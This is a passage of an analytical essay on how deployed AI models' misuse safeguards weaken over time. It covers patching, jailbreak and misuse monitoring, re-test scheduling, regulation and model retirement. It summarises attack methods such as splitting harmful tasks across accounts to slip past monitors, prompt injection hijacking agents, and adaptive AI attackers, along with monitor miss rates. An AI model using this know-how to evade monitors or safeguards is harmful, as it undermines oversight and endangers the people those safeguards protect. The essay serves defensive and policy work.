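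A provider can guard against such losses as software companies do, by testing each new version before release against every attack it has fixed. Those tests wouldn't be enough here, because the weakness to persuasion was much smaller in Fable 5 and might not have been on the list. The provider also needs to run a new attacker against both versions and report the results separately for each kind of harm, since an average would have hidden the improvement in child safety.

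### When patching is enough

Peng and colleagues suggest that rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges, because the provider can intervene before the damage becomes serious. In a long cyberattack, for example, a fix on the second day stops the rest of the attack if each exchange needs the jailbreak to work. Rapid response may be inadequate where one answer could cause great harm, as with some questions about biological weapons.

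Reducing that second kind of harm requires a safeguard that takes longer to break, rather than a lower exposure share. With a 30-day search and a three-day fix, attackers find about 11 breaks a year. Cutting the fix to half a day lowers the exposure share from 9% to under 2%, but the number of breaks rises slightly, to 12, because attackers start their next search sooner. Someone who needs only one answer, and is ready to ask as soon as a break appears, gets about as many chances as before.

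Repeated patching also blocks a growing share of harmless requests. Suppose each new filter wrongly blocks another 0.1% of them. Eleven patches a year would block about 1.1%, which customers may tolerate. If breaks take three days to find and half a day to fix, the provider needs 104 patches a year, which would block about 10%. A provider can slow this growth by retraining the filter on harmless requests each time, as Sangfor does, but testing those requests makes each fix take longer.

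The clearest sign that a safeguard needs redesigning is that successive breaks come faster and resemble one another, even though no more people are looking for them. The patches are then blocking individual attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Franco's results suggest that developers have dealt with ready-made disguises, which don't adapt to the target. These succeeded in under 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts against each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Attacks that reframe a request in a plausible context still work, and they give a filter that looks for suspicious wording little to catch.

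Redesign can mean training the model against a stronger attacker, adding a layer of defence that fails in different circumstances from the existing ones, or reserving a capability for approved customers. It takes far more effort than a patch. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, moving staff from other teams. But redesign also makes patching more effective, because the next break takes longer to find and each patch stays useful for longer. The UK AI Security Institute attributes recent progress in biology safeguards both to new layers of defence and to companies working harder to find universal jailbreaks and repair them quickly.

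## Monitoring for misuse and deciding when to re-test

A provider can only patch the breaks it knows about. It learns of them from outside reports, from monitoring traffic, and from re-testing its model by attacking it again. Monitoring runs all the time but misses attacks that look like ordinary use. Re-testing can find some of those, but a thorough test is expensive, so the provider has to decide when to run one.

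### What monitoring adds to a test before release

Before a release, testers have only the attacker models and jailbreaks available at the time, and they have to guess what attackers will want. Monitoring shows which jailbreaks people use and what they ask for after getting past the safeguards. It can also connect events that look unrelated. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty victims. They divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic discovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

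A monitor is also a safeguard, and like any other it can become less effective over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. Their dataset runs from February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages. The harmless messages come from real users of a public chatbot, but most of the jailbreaks come from sites where people share prompts. The team sampled 3,000 of them from 76 prompts on one such site, JailbreakChat, according to users' votes, and took most of the rest from other sites of this kind. The dates therefore show roughly when people were sharing a jailbreak, not when a provider received it.

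The team trained a classifier on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The odds of a miss grew 29-fold, doubling about every 1.9 months. That is much faster than the 4.8-month doubling time calculated earlier for a frozen model, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The attackers here were people trading prompts, not better attacker models. A classifier also does best on data that resembles its training set, so the initial 0.2% understates how often it would miss less familiar jailbreaks. Still, this is probably the closest thing to a published measurement of decay in one layer of protection.

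Regular retraining prevented nearly all of the decline. Each week the classifier labelled the new messages, and the team retrained it on those labels as if they were correct. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, the retrained classifier missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the one trained only once. Retraining on human labels gave the same 0.3% miss rate.

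Self-training needs enough labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. When the team began with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained classifier could not reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% with no retraining. When retrained on human labels instead, the classifier missed only 0.2% on either schedule.

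Self-training may work less well in a real service. The 76 JailbreakChat prompts supply about three-quarters of the attacks, so the same prompt recurs many times with different requests attached, which makes these attacks easy to detect once the classifier has learned the prompt. Attacks also make up one message in six, far more than a provider would expect. If only one message in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a detector with the same error rates would catch nearly all of the 100 jailbreaks in a million messages but would also flag 1,000 harmless messages. Only about one flag in eleven would be correct, so a classifier retrained on those flags would learn mostly from false alarms.

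Tests of other monitors have the same weakness. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists studies in which attacks made up 39% to 86% of the test cases. A provider can't tell from such a test how many false alarms its staff would read for each real attack.

### Recognising a jailbreak by what it does

A classifier trained on the wording of old jailbreaks may miss a new kind. Piet's team therefore built a second detector that tests a jailbreak's effect. It runs only when the model has given a harmful answer. A language model first separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it. The detector then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and runs them on a small model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the detector flags the original message as containing a universal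 jailbreak.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the behaviour detector caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. The retrained classifier caught 99.8% of all jailbreaks at the same rate, so wording is the better signal for familiar attacks. The behaviour detector did much better on two automated attack methods that weren't in the record. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 79% for one method and 51% for the other, while the retrained classifier caught 14% and 10%.

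This detector can't prevent the first harmful answer because it needs one to work from. It is more useful for alerting staff to a new technique and giving them examples for retraining the filter. It could also miss a jailbreak that works on the provider's model but not on the small one used for checking.

### Traffic from AI attackers

The jailbreaks in Piet's record are single messages written by people who weren't trying to evade the detector. Nobody seems to have published a similar dated record of traffic from AI attackers, which can revise an attack after each refusal. Researchers have instead tested detectors on kinds of attack absent from their training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*'s experiments, the success rate of Meta's LlamaGuard filter fell by 20% to 60% on such attacks.

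Training against an automated attacker seems to help. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that its developers keep training on examples from an attacker that also evolves. The filter recognised an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter compared. But those benchmarks are fixed, so the result doesn't show how long the filter would keep up with attackers if the training stopped.

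With AI agents, a monitor also has to raise the alarm in time, because an agent can do damage before the conversation ends. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, most of which a language model had written or completed. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. An alarm would be premature at message 1 and too late at message 71.

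Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, the monitors that judged the agent's actions rated the harmful one as more suspicious 95% of the time if the user had split up a harmful task, and 99% of the time if the attack was a prompt injection. Monitors that judged the content of the messages did little better than chance on prompt injection, at 52%. For split tasks, however, every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm when it would have been useful. A provider that looks only at how many attacks a monitor eventually flags will overestimate how much harm the monitor prevents.

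### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Many harmful tasks consist of parts that look harmless. Somebody who wants a job under a false identity can ask for a cover letter in one conversation and for interview answers in another. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much splitting a task this way helps an attacker. The attacker runs its own weak model, which has no refusals, and queries a strong hosted model with safeguards. The weak model divides the task, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers.

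The test needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and that a well-protected model would refuse. The team started with 4,800 candidates and kept those that Claude models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that had an answer on which several strong models without extensive refusals agreed. Only 50 biology questions remained. The table shows the share that the attacker answered correctly with each hosted model's help.

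| Hosted model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreak methods | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The questions are multiple-choice, so some correct answers are guesses. Even so, splitting tasks made by far the biggest difference for GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. A provider that strengthens its refusals may therefore push capable attackers towards splitting their tasks, because refusals are less effective against it.

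Filters that check one request at a time are bad at detecting a harmful task that an attacker has split into several requests. Given one request from a harmful task and one from a harmless task, Llama Guard picked out the harmful one 60% of the time when the attacker had split the task and 71% of the time when the attacker had used a jailbreak. Training the filter on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 76% and 89%.

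The team then tried judging users instead of requests. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests so far and gave them to a language model to read together. With a larger model as the judge, the figure for split tasks rose from 71% to 86%. An attacker can still open another account. They can also hide the harmful requests among many harmless ones, which made false alarms much more common. The provider also never sees the work that the attacker's own model does.

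Better free models will probably make splitting more effective. When the researchers trained the weak model to divide tasks better and let it use more parts, its success rate with o3 rose from 52.0% to 68.8%, although it had learned no more biology. Better splitting can therefore weaken safeguards even if no individual request becomes harder to refuse.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues extended the idea to several accounts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when it could split them up and pass the parts to GPT-5.2 in separate conversations. The standard monitor caught nearly every attack contained in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

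Brown, Bhargav and colleagues propose a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests. In tests with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while blocking something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 55% with the same share of harmless conversations affected. Grouping also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

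These gains are useful but modest, and they shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew. A large provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and interrupting 1.47% of them would affect many customers. Six testers made more than 100,000 attacks on the monitor over two months. Grouping unexpectedly helped it catch ordinary jailbreaks as well, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. An AI attacker that needs many tries would probably leave similar traces.

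### Calendar or event

A provider can't rely on monitoring alone to detect that a safeguard has weakened. A month with few alarms might mean that few people attacked the model, or that the monitor is missing newer attacks. To find out which, the provider has to run its own attacks on the model.

Re-testing on fixed dates is easy to plan and easy for outsiders to check. It also catches gradual changes, such as falling prices, that aren't tied to a single event. But a provider that tests every quarter could finish a test the day before a much better open-weight model comes out, then rely on an outdated result for three months. Panfilov therefore recommends re-evaluating deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model, but doesn't say how much stronger it has to be.

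A new class of attack is another good reason to re-test, but the provider has to notice it first. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a statistical check on whether incoming attacks come from a known method or a new one. Adding the check to two existing detectors raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks they flagged by 7 to 10 percentage points. *AdaptiveGuard* uses a similar signal, retraining only when an input looks unlike the data it was trained on. Either signal could also prompt a test of the whole service, since the model may not have been trained against a technique that is new to the filter.

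### Working out an interval

The growth formula gives a rough date for the next test. The provider needs the attack success rate (ASR) from its last test, the highest ASR it will tolerate, and the number of months in which the odds of success double:

interval = doubling time × log₂(tolerated odds / measured odds)

Suppose the measured ASR is 5% and the tolerance is 10%. The odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, at the start and 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, at the limit. They have to grow 2.11-fold, which takes 1.08 doublings. If the odds double every 4.8 months, the safeguard reaches the limit after about 5.2 months. Other starting points and doubling times give:

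| Measured ASR | Doubling in 3.2 months | Doubling in 4.8 months | Doubling in 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1 months | 16.6 months | 22.1 months |
| 2% | 7.8 months | 11.7 months | 15.6 months |
| 5% | 3.4 months | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 8% | 1.1 months | 1.7 months | 2.3 months |

A strong safeguard can go much longer between tests than a weak one, so testing every model on the same schedule makes little sense. The provider should also test earlier than the calculated date, because it needs time to act on the result. If a better filter takes three weeks to build, the test should come at least three weeks before that date.

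The re-test interval depends on how precisely the first success rate was measured. If the 5% comes from 10 successes in 200 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs up to 9%, and a safeguard whose true rate starts at 9% reaches the limit in less than a month. With 50 successes in 1,000 requests, the upper end is 6.5%, which leaves a little over three months. A cautious provider would calculate the re-test date from the upper end and could move that date later by running a larger first test.

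The formula also assumes that attackers improve steadily, but the best free attacker improves in jumps, when a better model is released. With the median slope, the safeguard in the example reaches its limit once the attacker's log-odds have risen by 0.43. If the best free model scored 0.80 on MMLU-Pro at the time of the test, a new one scoring 0.86 would bring the safeguard to its limit. If such a model comes out six weeks after the test, the ASR passes 10% that day, and a provider that waits for the 5.2-month date won't find out for nearly four months.

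Such a large step would be unusual. Among the record-setting open models released between May 2025 and April 2026, the largest single gain would have multiplied the odds of success by about 1.6. That would raise an ASR of 5% to 7.8% and cut the time left before it reaches the limit from 5.2 months to 1.9. A second release of the same size would then take the ASR past the limit.

The calendar and the event trigger work best together. When a strong open-weight model comes out, the provider can run it against the deployed service within days, using a few hundred requests. If it does clearly better than the previous best attacker, a full test should follow; otherwise, the provider can keep the calculated date. This check is worth running even when the new model's benchmark scores are unremarkable, since some models attack much better than their general ability suggests.

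### When the served system changes

A provider can re-test as soon as it changes its own filter or system prompt, but outsiders often can't tell that anything has changed. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on what they publish about changes to their models after release. Scores averaged 44% of the available points and ranged from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere. One person did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence.

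Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but none lets outsiders match those results to the model in service. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't say which snapshot OpenAI tested, so developers who call the dated snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 can't tell from it whether the results apply. Anthropic comes closest, because it says it tested the final released snapshot of Opus 4.7, but outsiders can't confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters now in service are the ones it tested.

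Part of this would be easy to fix. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version is unchanged. Terms of use are another obstacle, since six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for changes to a deployed system:

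| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Re-evaluate the model fully |
| Drift | A measurable shift in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter, routing rule or tool | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

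The proposal's thresholds are only illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could tune their systems to pass a known set of prompts. For safeguards, disclosure alone seems too weak a response to a new filter. Loosening a filter can make attacks much easier without changing the model's benchmark scores. That change would set off the capability trigger only if the provider ran the refusal tests on the whole service, including its filters.

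All three triggers also depend on a change to the system. If the model and its filters stayed the same, none of the triggers would prompt a re-test, however much attackers improved. A provider that adopted the proposal would therefore still need a separate trigger for improvements in attackers.

### What current rules require

In the European Union, the main text is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily and use to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose a "systemic risk", signatories promise a full risk assessment before release and again under certain later conditions. In between, they promise to monitor the model in use and run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. Suggested trigger points include those based on elapsed time, computing power or the number of people with access. The release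 of a better attacker model isn't among the suggestions, though a developer could add it.

The code comes closer to addressing the problem in its rules for reviewing a company's safety framework, the document that sets out how the company manages these risks. Signatories must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. One example of such a reason is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". This describes safeguard decay almost exactly, whatever its cause, and because it includes likely decay, a developer shouldn't wait for a successful attack before starting a review. But the review examines the company's procedures and needn't include attacking the model again.

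California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also relies on published frameworks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, says further duties apply when a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. An unmodified model is neither, even if attackers have improved a great deal since its release.

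At the rates estimated here, a safeguard can weaken considerably between annual reviews. If the odds of a successful attack double every 4.8 months, an ASR of 5% rises to about 23% in a year. SB 53 leaves room for a better trigger than a fixed annual date. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a developer's framework must cover any criteria that would prompt an update, so a developer could publicly commit to re-testing its deployed models whenever a new open-weight model attacks them clearly better than the last one did.

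## Retiring an old model

If a re-test shows that an old model's safeguards have weakened too far, the provider can withdraw the model. Withdrawal ends every attack on the model, but it also breaks any customer software that still depends on it. How soon the provider should withdraw it depends on what an attacker could still get from it and how long customers need to switch to another model.

### What an old model still offers an attacker

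One reasonable argument for keeping old models in service is that by the time their safeguards fail, those safeguards may no longer be preventing any harm. A free model that can jailbreak an old hosted model on most requests is probably about as capable as its target. Anyone can remove the free model's refusals, so somebody who wants harmful instructions can ask it directly.

Retiring a model only once freely available attackers match its capability is somewhat too late, because weaker attackers can also succeed. On the median curve, an equally capable attacker succeeds on 31% of requests, and a somewhat weaker one still succeeds on many. The table shows results for a frontier model whose free rivals start four months behind it in general ability and seven months behind on long cyberattacks, assuming that the best free attacker gains 1.0 log-odds a year. In the last column, the intercept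 is lowered by 2, as very heavy refusal training might do.

| Months after release | Have free models matched it on long cyberattacks? | ASR, median safeguards | ASR, much stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | No | 31% | 6% |
| 7 | Yes | 41% | 9% |
| 12 | Yes | 59% | 16% |
| 18 | Yes | 77% | 32% |

With median safeguards, the attack success rate doubles during the seven months when the hosted model is still better at cyberattacks than any freely available model. With the stronger safeguards, it stays below 10% during those months and reaches 32% only after free models have matched the hosted model's ability for most of a year. The argument for leaving old models alone is therefore strongest for models that were well protected at release.

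It also assumes that a free model with the same general ability has the same dangerous knowledge. A free model could match an old hosted model on MMLU-Pro and be much worse at virology, especially if its developer left virology material out of the training data. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity lags to other abilities. An attacker can also use the two models together, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did when they split cybersecurity tasks between a free model and a hosted one.

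A provider can test the argument for its own model by taking the harmful tasks that a jailbroken copy of the old model can do and giving them to the best free models with their refusals removed. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it checked whether weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5. If the free models do as well, the old model's misuse safeguards protect very little. If they do worse, the difference indicates what the safeguards still keep from attackers.

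The argument fails completely for prompt injection. Suppose a company's agent runs on a two-year-old snapshot, reads the company's email and can pay invoices. Someone who plants instructions in a message wants access to the mailbox and the payments, which a free model can't provide. If the attack success rate on the old model rises from 5% to 15% while free models catch up with it, the harm from misuse may fall to almost nothing, but the expected harm from hijacking triples. It may rise further if the company connects the agent to more of its systems. A provider should therefore set separate limits for misuse and hijacking, and expect old agents to reach the hijacking limit while the case for retiring an old chatbot is still weak.

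### The adaptation buffer

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, also called an adaptation buffer. While only closed models have a dangerous new ability, defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses. Once an open model catches up, attackers have the same ability without the safeguards. For cybersecurity, the buffer is now four to seven months.

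That is less time than many defenders need. Suppose a software company uses a new closed model to find a flaw and releases a patch on the first day. Moody's found a patching half-life of 87 days for flaws with known attacks. At that rate, 38% of the vulnerable systems would still be unpatched after four months and 18% after seven.

The buffer also depends on the closed model's safeguards. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak in the second month gets the new ability months before an open model offers it. Misuse safeguards therefore matter most early in a model's life, when ordinary retirement is too slow to help. Even if a provider announced on launch day that it would withdraw a model in six months, the model would stay in service for most or all of the buffer. The provider needs measures that work within days, such as new filters and account bans.

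### How long providers keep a model

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists a date before which the company won't retire each current model, usually a year after release. Google Cloud lists such dates for some models.

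Actual notice periods have been both longer and shorter than these minimums. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for several models in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for each of the seven it has named for retirement since that December. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its developer service on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is half the promised notice and that OpenAI gave no reason. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance concerns, which may explain the timing, but outsiders can't tell.

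Google often redirects customers to a newer model instead of cutting them off. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, deprecated it eight weeks later, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, it limited the older Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. The reference entry *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that from 1 December requests for that model also go to 3.8 Flash, at the newer model's prices.

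| Model | Notice | Time from the snapshot's date to the end of service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 3 months | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | 6 months | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 days | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None in the changelog | 8 weeks, then redirected |

These examples are fairly typical. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. Model developers announced a version's retirement after a median of 11 months and stopped serving it after 16. Under the assumptions of the first table, a frontier model with median safeguards would have an ASR of 55% at the announcement and 72% when service ended. With the stronger safeguards, the figures would be 14% and 26%.

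By the time of the announcement, a version's share of the marketplace's revenue had fallen to about a fortieth of its peak, partly because the whole market was growing about twelvefold a year. Frontier versions still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than before, so many still had plenty of customers. Zhang and colleagues also expect large companies, which are mostly absent from the marketplace, to move to newer models more slowly.

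Providers seldom give safety as their reason for retiring a model. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and mentions safety risks only as a drawback of retirement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, as of August 2026, attributes recent shutdowns to declining use, reliability and a wish to simplify the choice of model. None of these notices cites safeguards that have weakened since release. A schedule based on capacity and demand could still retire a model with weak safeguards in time, but only by coincidence.

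### What customers do when a model is retired

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how software projects respond to retirement by searching GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that replaced a model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim matched 5,139 changes to an official retirement. Of these, 3,933 involved models or services that had been shut down by the time of the study, and 72% of those 3,933 changes came after the shutdown date.

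Two people checked a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were real migrations. False matches were more common among the changes made before a shutdown, so correcting for them raised the late share to 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

Longer notice seems to help customers migrate before a shutdown. In the study, 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models, which mostly had 60 to 114 days' notice, came after the shutdown. Customers of OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, had a year's notice, and only 13% were late. This comparison probably overstates the effect of notice, because Assistants API customers had to rewrite code and so had more reason to plan ahead, whereas replacing a model often means changing one name. Among OpenAI models with about six months' notice, the uncorrected share of late migrations ranged from 59% to 97%.

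Kim estimates that making the notice period 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by about three quarters. The chance of a late migration would then fall from 89% with 60 days' notice to about 64% with six months and 41% with a year. The one-year estimate is still three times the Assistants API's figure.

A late migration also doesn't always mean that something broke. The checkers classed 40% of the real late migrations as repairs to working products. Applied to the 82%, that rate means about a third of all the migrations were repairs after a shutdown. Some failures were hard to notice. One application that identified dog breeds hid the error and returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

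The sample probably overstates how late customers are. Kim excluded changes made more than 30 days before the retirement notice, which leaves out everyone who had already moved to a better model. One of the search terms was an error message that usually appears only after a shutdown. The study also covers only public code whose developers named the old model when they described the change, and the search returned a limited number of results for each period. Companies with private code and staff who watch for notices may switch earlier. However, the sample also omits projects that never replaced the model, which makes customers look less late.

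Customers who are slow to update are less of a security problem when a model is retired than when ordinary software is patched. Unpatched software remains open to attack, but a retired model is no longer available, so customers who still depend on it have an outage instead. Attackers can exploit the old model during the notice period, when it is still available to everyone. Longer notice therefore prevents some outages but keeps a weakened safeguard in use for longer.

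### When to announce a retirement

Because a retirement takes effect only when the notice runs out, the provider has to announce it before the safeguard reaches its limit:

latest announcement date = expected date of reaching the limit − notice period

The same calculation gives the expected date and the re-test interval. Suppose a provider tests a model on 1 March, finds an ASR of about 5%, and expects it to reach the tolerated 10% on 1 August. With six months' notice, the model stays in service until 1 September, a month past that date, even if the provider announces its retirement on the day of the test. With two months' notice, the provider could wait until 1 June to announce the retirement.

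If the odds of success double every 4.8 months, the ASR would be only 11.4% on 1 September, one month after reaching the limit. But a strong open-weight release during the notice period could put attackers ahead of this trend. If it raised the odds by a factor of 1.6, as the largest recent step did, the ASR would be 17% by that date. A year's notice would end seven months after the ASR reached the limit, with the ASR at 23% even without such a release.

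The same rule gives the ASR at which a provider must announce a retirement. For a tolerance of 10%:

| Notice period | Odds double in 3.2 months | Odds double in 4.8 months | Odds double in 6.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6.7% | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| 3 months | 5.5% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| 6 months | 2.9% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 12 months | 0.8% | 1.9% | 2.9% |

A provider that gives a year's notice before retiring a model would have to decide on very weak evidence, because it would have to act when the attack success rate (ASR) is around 2% and the model still looks sound. In a test with 200 requests, that rate means four successful attacks, too few to distinguish reliably from two or eight.

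A provider could avoid this by setting a final date at launch. Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire a model, but a safeguard needs a date by which the model will be gone. Customers would then have all the notice they need, and the provider could still retire the model early in an emergency. The date would have to be firm. Google published an "earliest" shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash and later postponed the shutdown by two months. Kim found that customers left at a nearly constant rate from February to July 2026, with no rush before the deadline.

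The calculation should use the date the last host withdraws the model. Amazon sets its own retirement schedule for Claude models on Bedrock, as Google does for the Claude models it manages, so a model can remain available from either company after Anthropic has stopped serving it. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. A small group of known customers is unlikely to misuse the model, but attackers could still hijack those customers' agents.

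### Steps short of retirement

A provider can also narrow what an old model does, or who can use it. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | Takes effect in | Mainly prevents | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer filters around the old weights | Days to weeks | Misuse and some planted instructions | The model's own weak refusals |
| Removing tools and permissions | Hours to days | Damage by hijacked agents | Harmful text |
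| Verified customers only | Days to weeks | Anonymous misuse | Hijacking and stolen accounts |
| Redirecting requests to a newer model | Hours | Attacks that work only on the old model | Untested changes in customers' products |
| Emergency withdrawal | Minutes to hours | All attacks through that service | Outages for every customer |
| Retirement with notice | Months | All attacks, once the notice ends | Exposure until then |

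Adding newer filters is usually the best first step, because customers don't have to change anything. If the filters halve the odds of a successful attack, they also postpone the limit by one doubling time, or 4.8 months in the example. The limit would then be nearly ten months away, so six months' notice would be enough.

As a model's refusals weaken, the filter in front of it has to become stricter to stop the same share of attacks. Suppose the old model's refusals fail on 20% of attacks and the filter misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the refusals later fail on 60% of attacks, 3% get past both, and returning to 1% would require a filter that misses only 1.7%. Such a filter would probably block more legitimate requests too, so at some point customers may be better off with a newer model.

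Removing an old agent's tools protects against hijacking better than restricting the model to verified customers. A hijacked model that can't send email or make payments does little damage, and the customer can remove these permissions without waiting for the provider. Restricting access hardly helps against hijacking because the customer is the victim, but it works better when the user might misuse the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two access tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders, introduced in August 2026. A provider could limit an old model's riskiest uses in the same way. Google restricted Gemini 2.5 to past users to save capacity, but this also stops attackers from opening new accounts to reach the model.

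Redirecting requests avoids the outages that Kim's study recorded. Like an automatic software update, it requires no action from customers, but their products start running on a model they may never have tested. If a customer relies on a fixed snapshot, for instance in medical software, an error message may be safer than a different answer under the old model's name.

Withdrawing a model in an emergency gives customers no time to prepare, so it makes sense only if the break in its safeguards is severe and no narrower measure will contain it. In August 2026, OpenAI promised as much notice as reasonably possible when safety forces an early retirement. A provider could reduce the disruption by naming a fallback model in advance and letting customers test it.

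### What users and researchers lose

Some people want a particular old model, even when a more capable one is available. GPT-4o is the best-documented case. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it after users objected. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement of the final removal that some of those users had needed more time to move their work. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice and 641 days after its release, by the count in Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Business customers could use it inside customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers kept access for longer.

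Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, perhaps 100,000 people. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep it. In them, people described relationships and habits they had built with the model and doubted that its replacements were adequate. Wu found the posts by searching for the campaign's hashtag, so they show why people objected but can't be used to estimate how common the objections were.

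Newer safeguards wouldn't have satisfied all of these users. Some complained about GPT-5.2 partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect health concerns and discourage close attachments to the model. In September 2025, OpenAI also began switching some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. This switching added a newer safeguard to an old model, and it became part of the dispute.

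Users' attachment to an old model is a good reason to give longer notice before retiring it from a consumer product. It is a much weaker reason to leave the model connected to email, payments or company files, since conversation needs none of them. A provider could keep a chat-only version for existing users and retire the version that acts as an agent. If the conversations harm some users, removing tools won't help, and the provider has to weigh that harm against the distress of losing the model.

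When a provider retires a model, researchers can no longer repeat experiments on it. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback, has committed to preserving its models' weights, and hopes to make past models available again. Preserving the weights doesn't help outside researchers unless they can use them. vale.rocks' *AI Model History Is Being Lost* discusses a proposal by Johnson and Obradovich that would let researchers have old models redeployed on request. This would take much less capacity than keeping the models available to the public, and the provider could restrict access to approved researchers.

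Researchers can't study safeguard decay without old models, and many snapshots now disappear after little more than a year. For such a study, the provider would have to preserve the filters and system prompt along with the weights. Sometimes the right weights are unavailable too. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of the last version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### Models that nobody can recall

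The developer of an open-weight model can't retire it, because downloaded copies keep working. AISI counts this as a benefit of open models, because users can build on a model that no provider can change or withdraw. GPT-4o's users and many researchers would have welcomed that. But attackers can also keep their copies and remove the refusals.

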